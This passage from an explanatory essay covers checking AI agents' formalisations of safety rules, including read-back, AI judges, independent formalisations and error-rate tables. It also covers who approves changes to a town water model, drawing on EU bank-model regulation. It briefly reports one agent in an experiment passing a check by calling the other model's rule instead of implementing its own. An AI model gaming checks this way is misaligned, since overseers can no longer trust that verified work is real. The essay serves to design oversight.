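Mei and Douglas also remove the comments from the code, so that the agent can't repeat a description of what the code was supposed to mean. A good read-back of the town's faulty definition would be: "Water is harmful if the number of milligrams divided by the number of litres, rounded down, is more than 4." A reader who doesn't know Lean could ask why the definition rounds down.

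On Prove2Me, people must confirm the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone results one by one. Agents may add any number of intermediate results without review, since a strange intermediate result can't make a proved theorem false. The method still depends on what people choose to compare. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on the platform. Five had the status "Proved", but two of those covered only special cases of the general claim.

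An AI judge can make the comparison instead of a person, but somewhat less reliably. Mei and Douglas tested several methods on 471 formal statements, many of which they had deliberately made wrong. Their own method combines read-back, a direct comparison by an AI judge, numerical tests and the vacuity checks.

| Method | Wrong statements among those accepted | Correct statements flagged by mistake |
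|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas' combined checks | 5 of 105 (4.8 per cent) | 45.1 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 as the only judge | 28 of 178 (15.7 per cent) | 17.6 per cent |
| Opus 4.6 as the only judge | 72 of 232 (31.0 per cent) | 12.1 per cent |

The combined checks let through far fewer errors but rejected almost half of the correct statements, which people or other agents then have to recheck. That extra work seems acceptable for a definition of "harmful", which the town will seldom change, but it would be a heavy burden for a pipe model that engineers revise every week.

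Read-back can't find a fault in the original text. In one of Mei and Douglas's cases, an agent accurately translated a textbook-style claim, and the AI judges correctly found that the two versions matched. The claim was false, but only the numerical test, which tried particular functions, found a counterexample. The handbook theorem also passed read-back, because nobody noticed that "ordered by real part" was impossible.

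### Comparing separate formalisations

Two agents could also formalise the same text without seeing each other's work, and a program could then compare the results. Any disagreement points to a mistake or to an ambiguity in the text. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested this on 96 clinical-trial documents, which use criteria such as age and blood values to limit who may take part. One model wrote the criteria as a formal rule. Another model, which had not seen the rule's thresholds, wrote a program that had to satisfy the rule.

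When the same model did both jobs, the results agreed in 59.3 per cent of the documents that Maji could evaluate. The most capable pair of models agreed in only 34.4 per cent and contradicted each other in 42.7 per cent. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because Maji told one model to keep to the literal wording and the other to infer what the doctors intended. Even a perfect pair might have disagreed. The figures still show how much two readings of a fairly precise text can differ.

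The agents must work independently. In an early version of the experiment, both models received the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 documents passed on the first attempt because the list left nothing for the models to interpret differently. In a later run, one program passed by calling the other model's rule instead of implementing its own.

Separate agents may make the same mistake. *M2F* (2026), a system that formalises textbooks, relies on human auditors to judge whether a statement is faithful, because models reviewing other models' work can fail in the same ways. For example, two agents trained on similar data might both assume that "resident" means someone with a water account.

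Proofs that two formalisations are equivalent also need care, because any two provable statements are equivalent in ordinary logic, whatever they are about. *SemantEq* (2026) therefore inspects the equivalence proof and accepts it only if every part of the argument derives one statement from the other. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) adds that equivalent statements are true in the same circumstances but don't necessarily make the claim in the original text. The same paper used equivalence proofs to catch reviewers' errors, finding that four statements that had failed review were equivalent to versions that human reviewers had accepted.

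### When there is no agreed statement to compare with

The mechanical checks work as well for a water supply as for algebra, because comparing syntax trees, listing axioms and looking for contradictions don't depend on what the words mean. Checks of meaning work less well for a water supply. Reviewers of the Riemann hypothesis proof did not have to read its 17.4 million lines, because they could confirm that its final statement matched the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib and then run independent proof checkers on the rest.

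A safety theorem's meaning also depends on the world model, so the town's reviewers have much more to read. They can skip intermediate results, but not the parts of the model that describe the pipes, the demand patterns and the ways the valve can fail.

Assumptions also play a different role in safety proofs than in mathematics. A theorem with an extra condition is still true, and its readers know when it applies, but each assumption in a safety proof is a claim about the town, which can be false. For example, someone who knows valves has to point out that "the dosing valve always closes on command" is false, because the assumption contradicts nothing and so passes a vacuity check, and it would appear accurately in a read-back.

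The parties also need something to compare a read-back with. For "harmful", the town can use the ratified wording, "more than 4 milligrams per litre at any hour". If it replaces that wording with a learned predicate, the read-back can be little more than "a dose is harmful when the network classifies it as harmful". The parties could compare the network's classifications with doctors' judgements of borderline cases, but only where the doctors agree.

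A new term may have no ratified wording. Suppose the parties agree to forbid "harm to vulnerable people", and two agents formalise it separately. One limits the peak dose to infants, and the other limits the total dose to kidney patients over a month. Both may have read the phrase correctly. Mathematicians who disagree about a formalisation can usually go back to the theorem it was meant to express, but the town has only the phrase that both agents started from.

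## Deciding which changes need an amendment and who approves them

When a phrase such as "harm to vulnerable people" has two reasonable readings, only the parties can choose between them, and they should do so through the amendment procedure. Other changes are harder to classify. For example, a new figure for how often the dosing valve sticks is a matter of evidence, but adopting it could allow a plan that the parties rejected. The town therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes go to a vote.

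### What could count as an amendment

The strictest rule treats every change to the world model or the definitions as an amendment, so the parties vote on each one and nobody has to argue about how important it is. Under such a rule, JPMorgan's investment office couldn't have halved its measured risk with only a technical team's approval. But the town recomputes its disinfectant breakdown rate every week. With a 30-day notice period, about four updates would always be waiting, and the verifier's figure would always be at least a month old. The parties would also have to vote on the rate 52 times a year, and after approving dozens of harmless updates, few people would read the next one closely.

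A narrower rule requires an amendment only for changes to the definitions, which contain most of the value judgements. A program can easily enforce this rule by comparing hashes. But deleting the stuck valve from the world model lets plan C pass without any change to the definitions. Anyone who wanted a looser definition would therefore have a reason to get the same effect by changing the model or the sensors.

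The town could instead sort changes by their effect on the permitted set. This treats the higher threshold and the deleted valve failure as equally serious, and leaves engineers free to make changes that permit nothing new. However, somebody has to measure the effect before anyone knows who should approve the change, and some effects are hard to measure. The town can therefore add a short list of changes that always need an amendment, whatever their measured effect. European bank regulators similarly combine lists and measurements.

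### Three routes for a proposed change

The town could ask these questions about each proposed change, in order:

1. Does it change the meaning of the agreed sentence or a definition, or alter an update rule or these sorting rules? If so, it needs a full amendment.
2. Does the new model lack something that a definition refers to? If so, the translation into the new model's terms needs a full amendment.
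3. Did an approved update rule produce it, or has someone proved that it permits no new plan? If so, the operator records it and notifies the parties.
4. If none of these applies, the operator gives advance notice, and any party may object.

| Route | Who decides | When the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Record and notify | The operator | At once, with notice to all parties within a week |
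| Advance notice | An independent reviewer, if a party objects or the effect is large | After 30 days, or when the reviewer approves it |
| Full amendment | The parties | After the vote |

The parties appoint the reviewer jointly, and the operator can't dismiss the reviewer. An effect counts as large if the change would permit a plan with a baseline risk above 2 per 10,000, twice the limit. Changes with large effects need the parties' explicit approval.

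Question 1 covers stricter definitions as well as looser ones. Lowering the threshold for "harmful" to 3 mg/L wouldn't permit anything new, but the operator agreed to 4 mg/L and would have to pay for the difference. Correcting a spelling mistake in a definition doesn't change its meaning, so the correction only needs to be recorded.

### Four changes at the waterworks

Suppose an approved update rule lets the operator recompute, from new data, how much disinfectant the water loses on its way to the first homes, provided the result is between 25 and 35 per cent. This week's samples raise the figure from 30 to 32 per cent. Water that leaves the works at 5 mg/L should now reach those homes at 3.4 mg/L instead of 3.5, so the verifier may permit slightly stronger doses. The operator still applies the update at once, because the parties accepted changes of this size when they approved the rule.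 A result of 40 per cent would be outside the range and require advance notice.

Deleting the stuck-valve failure requires advance notice. It also needs the reviewer's approval, because it would permit plan C, whose baseline risk of 6.0 is well above 2. If the engineers want to delete the failure only because including it makes verification take too long, the reviewer should refuse, since verification time is not evidence about the valve.

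If the company has bought a better valve, the reviewer can work out how much better it needs to be. Plan C has a risk of 0.5 from other causes, so it passes only if the valve contributes no more than another 0.5, compared with 5.5 now. The new valve must stick at most one-eleventh as often as the old one. Suppose the old one stuck once in 1,000 closings. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the new one sticks less than once in 11,000, the company needs about 33,000 closings without a failure, which would take about four days on a test rig that closes the valve every ten seconds. Even then, the reviewer should approve a lower probability instead of a deletion, since no number of tests can show that a valve never sticks. The rig also can't show how the valve will behave after ten years in hard water.

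**Raising the threshold to 5 mg/L** needs a full amendment, even if toxicologists strongly support it, because the threshold includes a value judgement. The ballot should give the result under both definitions. Plan C's risk of 0.9 per 10,000 under the new definition looks acceptable only if voters don't know that the chance of somebody receiving more than 4 mg/L is still 6.0 per 10,000.

**Replacing the ontology.** The model built from billing records has no "resident" category, so question 2 applies. The operator can start using the new model before the vote if the two models agree about accidents and the operator adopts the cautious translation, which counts everyone who drinks the water as a resident. That translation forbids plan B, so the operator will want a narrower one. Only the parties can approve a translation that protects fewer people than the old rule. They could authorise the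 reviewer in advance to approve translations that only restore the old rule, such as one that leaves out holiday guests.

### How European regulators sort changes to banks' models

Banks in the EU may, with permission, use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold in case loans go bad. The model estimates how risky each loan is, and riskier loans add more to the bank's total, called its risk-weighted exposure. If a new model lowers that total, the bank needs less capital, so it has an interest in a permissive model, much like a water company that wants to run plan C.

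The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets three routes for changes to these models. Material changes need the supervisor's permission. For some others, the bank must notify the supervisor at least two months before using the new model. It reports the rest afterwards, at least once a year. A change goes to one of the stricter routes if it appears on a list in the regulation's annex or reduces risk-weighted exposure by enough:

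| Fall in risk-weighted exposure for credit risk | Route |
|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent or more of the whole banking group's total | Prior permission |
| 15 per cent or more of the total for the loans that the model covers | Prior permission |
| At least 5 per cent, but less than 15, of the total for the loans that the model covers | Two months' notice |
| Less than any of these | Notice afterwards |

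Suppose a bank's total is €100 billion, of which €20 billion comes from mortgages rated by one model. A change that cuts the mortgage figure by €1.2 billion lowers it by 6 per cent and the total by 1.2 per cent, so the bank must give two months' notice. A cut of €1.6 billion is still only 8 per cent of the mortgage figure, but it needs permission because it is 1.6 per cent of the total.

Under the European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026), written for the European Commission, supervisors can use the two months to reclassify the change as material, which blocks it until they approve it. To measure the change's effect, the bank applies the old and new models to the same loans on the same date, so that any difference comes from the model. If it can't calculate the effect precisely, it may use a representative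 sample.

The credit-risk thresholds apply only to decreases, so a new model could make loans to property developers look safer and loans to farmers look riskier while leaving the total unchanged. The annex covers this gap by also requiring permission for changes that significantly alter the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across risk grades. The thresholds that the European Commission added in 2015 for market-risk models applied to changes in either direction. A change was material if it moved a relevant risk figure by 10 per cent or more, or the overall total by 5 per cent, during a test lasting up to 15 business days. The bank could end the test after the first day if the figure had moved by less than 1 per cent.

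Percentages suit banks better than the town because a bank's required capital changes gradually with its risk-weighted exposure, whereas a dosing plan either passes or fails. A 10 per cent reduction in calculated risk would permit a plan now at 1.1 per 10,000, but an 80 per cent reduction would still leave plan C over the limit, at 1.2. The town should therefore check first for newly permitted plans and use the size of the reduction only to decide how closely to examine the change.

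### The definition of default

The term "default" in a bank's model works much like "harmful" in the town's rule. A borrower is in default when a significant payment is more than 90 days late, or when the bank has other reasons to think the borrower is unlikely to pay. Every estimate of how often borrowers default depends on this definition. Under the 2014 regulation, a bank needs permission for any change to the definition, however small the effect on its figures.

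The EBA's draft would relax this rule. Permission would still be automatic for a change in the level at which the bank applies the definition to retail customers, for example from the whole borrower to each separate loan. For other changes, the bank would calculate

(loans newly classified as in default + loans no longer classified as in default) ÷ defaults before the change.

If a bank has 1,000 defaults and a new definition removes 60 and adds 60 others, the total is unchanged but the ratio is 12 per cent, because it counts both the removals and the additions. The formula would also detect this kind of change in the town's learned predicate, where retraining could leave the number of harmful doses in the test cases unchanged while reclassifying the ones given to infants.

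But each bank would choose the ratio at which it needs permission. A bank with a threshold of 10 per cent would have to wait for approval of the change above, while one with a threshold of 15 per cent would only have to give notice. Several respondents to the consultation wanted a common threshold to keep conditions equal between countries. The EBA declined because banks' models, portfolios and practices vary too much. It expects banks to tell supervisors which measure they have chosen, but under the draft a bank that changes its own policy for sorting changes need only give notice afterwards. The town shouldn't copy this, because an operator could avoid review by raising the threshold. Question 1 prevents this by requiring a full amendment for changes to the sorting rules.

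### Why the EBA wants fewer changes to need permission

The EBA published its draft in March 2026 after ten years' experience with the rules. Its main reason is that requests for permission had left supervisors too little time to investigate risks on their own initiative. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' models in 2025. More than 90 per cent of them followed a bank's request to use a new model or make a material change, according to the ECB (2026).

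The delays also kept inferior models in use. Respondents to the EBA's consultation reported that some approvals had taken several years, and the EBA acknowledged that the process delayed the repair of known deficiencies. It also noted that newer banking rules set minimums for some results, which limits how far a permissive model can reduce a bank's required capital.

Under the draft, many kinds of change that now need permission, such as adding a new factor to a model or correcting data and then recalibrating, would need only advance notice unless they exceeded a numerical threshold. Fundamental redesigns would still need permission. Switching from a simple linear model to a neural network would count as one because it makes the model harder to explain and challenge.

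The EBA considered relying on the numerical thresholds alone, but judged that the resulting cut of about 70 per cent in the number of material changes was unwarranted. A change in how a model ranks borrowers may affect the bank's capital only at another stage of the business cycle, so measuring the effect today can miss it. The town would have the same problem if engineers altered the summer demand patterns and then tested the new model on winter plans. The EBA also rejected a proposal to require permission only when a change both appeared on the list and exceeded a threshold, since a large reduction could then escape review if nobody had thought to list its cause. Lowering the thresholds would have produced mostly false alarms.

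The EBA says the reform entails "a higher risk tolerance" among supervisors. The estimate of the reform's effects is uncertain because it relies on investigations from 2022 to 2024, when banks were making unusually large repairs to their models.

The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)*, 2026). The draft takes effect only after the EU endorses and publishes it. In early July 2026, the EU's official text of the regulation included no amendments since 2015, so the stricter criteria still applied.

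### Changes foreseen at the first assessment

Regulators of medical devices and AI systems also let developers get planned changes approved in advance. Under FDA guidance issued in August 2025, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

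The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a related rule on "substantial modification". A high-risk AI system that undergoes one must go through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

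The American agency reviews a change control plan before authorising it, but under the AI Act many providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Such a provider could try to describe its planned changes so broadly that almost any later change would count as foreseen. If the town's update rule allowed the operator to "improve the pipe model as new data become available", that wording could cover deleting the stuck valve. The rule should name the quantity that may change, the data and method the operator must use, and the range of acceptable results.

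Banks have less freedom to update their models automatically. Some respondents told the EBA that routine recalibration should be treated more lightly and that the current rules might deter banks from using machine learning. The EBA still requires banks to report these updates. They can do so afterwards if they only add the latest year of data, but must usually give advance notice of larger updates. The EBA argued that credit risk should not change often, so a model that needs frequent updates needs an explanation. This reasoning would suit the list of ways the valve can fail, but not the town's breakdown rate if temperature and flow changed it from week to week.

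### Who classifies a change, and who has to prove what

The person proposing a change usually knows the most about it, but also has a reason to choose the easiest approval route. European banks classify their own changes, and supervisors can overrule them. The EBA's draft adds that an independent reviewer inside the bank must review each classification, and that the bank must explain whether the change repairs a known fault. If in doubt, the bank must choose the stricter category.

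The town could let its engineers suggest a route for each change and have a program compare the new model with the baseline before anyone accepts the suggestion. The reviewer could then check a random tenth of the changes that engineers had only recorded. If ten of those should have taken a stricter route, the reviewer would have about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one. If the reviewer found a serious misclassification, they could take over the sorting for the next six months.

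The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to permit more. Searching for newly permitted plans and finding none is therefore not enough to qualify a change for the record-and-notify route. Similarly, the EBA requires a bank to get permission before applying an existing model to new kinds of loan, unless the bank can prove that the data behind the model are representative of those loans. If the water company begins sending tankers to a neighbouring village, it should have to show that its model works for water that has spent hours in a tanker.

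The approval needed for a change to the tests should also depend on whether it loosens or tightens them. Under the EBA's draft, a bank must give advance notice if it removes a test of its model or lowers the pass mark, but it can give notice afterwards if the change clearly makes the tests stricter. The town could let anyone add a case to its case library immediately but hold every deletion until the reviewer approves it.

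### What counts as one change

A developer can avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into small ones. The 2014 regulation forbids this. Under the EBA's draft, changes that a bank makes to the same model at the same time count as one, and so do changes of the same kind made at different times. For instance, if a bank changes how it estimates the money it recovers by selling collateral, and applies the new method first to houses and later to offices, it has to add the two effects together.

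An exception in the draft weakens this rule. If a change takes more than a year to introduce, the bank may notify the supervisor of a phased plan and test each phase against the thresholds separately. Two phases that each reduce a model's risk-weighted exposure by 12 per cent would together reduce it by about 23 per cent, though neither would reach the 15 per cent threshold.

The draft also counts a change that affects several models as a separate change to each. Suppose three models each cover a tenth of a bank's total, and one new method lowers each model's figure by 10 per cent. Each reduction is 1 per cent of the bank's total, so none reaches the threshold of 1.5 or 15 per cent, even though the total falls by 3 per cent. The EBA chose this approach partly to reduce the burden on banks. Comparing each new version of the town's model with the ratified baseline avoids both problems, because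 it includes all the changes since the last vote.

When changes are grouped, a reviewer can miss a loosening that comes with a useful correction. A bank that bundles several changes would have to report the effect of each one. The town should do the same and let the reviewer approve some changes in a package without the others.

The parties also need to distinguish a new model from new data in the old one. The EBA's test is whether the model's construction changes, so re-estimating a model from new data counts as a change, but updating the list of loans to which a bank applies it does not. By that test, recomputing the breakdown rate would change the town's model, but entering today's flow readings would not. The test would also miss a clerk's deletion of a street from the register of homes, because that changes only the data. For the town, a change should therefore mean any difference from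 the baseline in an item on the dependency list, except in readings that the baseline identifies as expected to vary.

The reason for a change should not exempt it from the amendment process. Some banks asked for lighter treatment of changes that a supervisor had ordered, and the European Banking Authority refused. Similarly, a health inspector may be right to tell the water company to replace its pipe model, but the new model can still leave out the stuck valve.

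### What runs while a review is pending

The ECB announced in March 2026 that from 1 October it would let banks start using materially changed models soon after submitting a complete application. The bank's internal control staff must first credibly confirm that the model meets the rules. If the new model lowers the bank's risk weights, a temporary floor keeps them at or above 98 per cent of their current level until the ECB has investigated on site. The ECB can still make the bank wait in sensitive cases, but KPMG, a consultancy that advises banks on such applications, points out that the ECB has not clearly defined these.

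Applied to the town, the floor would work like this:

interim risk = the higher of (risk under the new model) and (0.98 × risk at the baseline).

If the new model puts plan C's risk at 0.5, the plan's interim risk is 5.88 and it stays forbidden. Only plans with a baseline risk of up to about 1.02 could become permitted before the review.

The town should replace 0.98 with 1, as the ECB does when a bank extends a model to new loans. Under the resulting interim rule, requirements can tighten at once but relax only after review. The stricter value is justified because a harmful dose can't be undone, whereas a bank that held too little capital can raise more if it hasn't failed in the meantime. The town should also calculate the floor from the ratified baseline, so that a series of small reductions can't add up.

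### Reversing a wrong classification

Some misclassified changes will take effect before anyone notices. Supervisors can still challenge a change after the two months' notice that banks give, because the 2014 regulation lets them act on a notified change at any time. KPMG warns that an inspection under the ECB's faster process could force a bank to reverse a change already in use.

For the town, a reversal could take these steps:

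1. The operator stops using any plan that passes only because of the disputed change.
2. The verifier goes back to the baseline for anything that the change had loosened, but keeps every correction that made the model stricter.
3. The operator reruns all the plans it has used since the change through the baseline model, to find out what risk it imposed and on whom.
4. The change goes through the correct route as if it were new.

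The second step matters because restoring the whole old model could be dangerous. Suppose one update both deleted the stuck valve and recorded the replacement of the iron main. Restoring the old model would also bring back the outdated figure for disinfectant loss. The third step requires the operator to keep its plans and the model versions that go with them. Without these records, residents could learn that the operator had broken the rule but not whether their street had been at risk.

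### Overloaded reviewers

The banks' experience is a serious argument against reviewing changes by effect. Supervisors with legal powers and professional staff fell behind even when people wrote the models. AI agents could propose changes to the town's model every hour, and many of them might permit at least one new plan.

Routine changes can stay out of the approval queue if an approved update rule covers them, and so can other changes if there is a proof that they permit nothing new. The operator could combine the remaining proposals into one release every three months, listing the effect of each part separately. An urgent repair that makes the model stricter would not have to wait for the next release.

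The parties should also decide what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. If a change takes effect automatically after 30 days, someone could submit 200 notices in a month and expect the reviewer to miss the important one. A limit of, say, ten open notices would prevent this. For changes with a large effect, the old rule should stay in force if the deadline passes without a decision. A slow review then delays the operator's change, which gives the operator a reason to send fewer proposals with better evidence and to help pay for more reviewers.

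This does not remove the trade-off that led the EBA to relax its rules. If good corrections wait for years, the town has to keep using overly cautious plans, and engineers may stop looking for improvements they don't expect to use. The parties could publish how long reviews take and how often the reviewer refuses a change. If the reviewer has approved 100 similar changes without finding a fault, the parties could vote to write an update rule for that kind of change.

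### Vetoes over corrections

Whoever holds a veto can also use it for their own benefit. Suppose a new water main raises plan B's real risk to 2.0 per 10,000, and engineers propose a correction that would forbid the plan. An operator that saves money with plan B would want to block the correction. It can't do so under the three routes, because a correction that permits no new plan takes effect without anyone's consent.

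A party might also block a correction that would rightly permit more plans. A firm that hopes to take over the water company's contract could object to every new model that lowered the company's costs, or withdraw its objections in return for a favour. The right to object should therefore be weaker than a veto. An objector would have to identify a plan that the change wrongly permits, a failure that the model leaves out, or a flaw in the evidence. The reviewer would then decide within a fixed time and publish the reasons. In an emergency, the reviewer could temporarily approve the change while considering the objection.

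This moves much of the power to the reviewer, whom an interested party may also capture. The operator might offer the reviewer's staff better-paid jobs, or the parties might cut the reviewer's budget after an unwelcome decision. The EBA's draft addresses a similar danger inside banks by requiring a bank to give notice before it changes the position or responsibilities of the unit that checks its models, because the change could affect the unit's "countervailing power". The town could go further and require a full amendment to replace the reviewer or reduce its budget. It could also let a majority of the parties overturn any decision by the reviewer that would permit more plans, after seeing which plans those are and whom they might harm.
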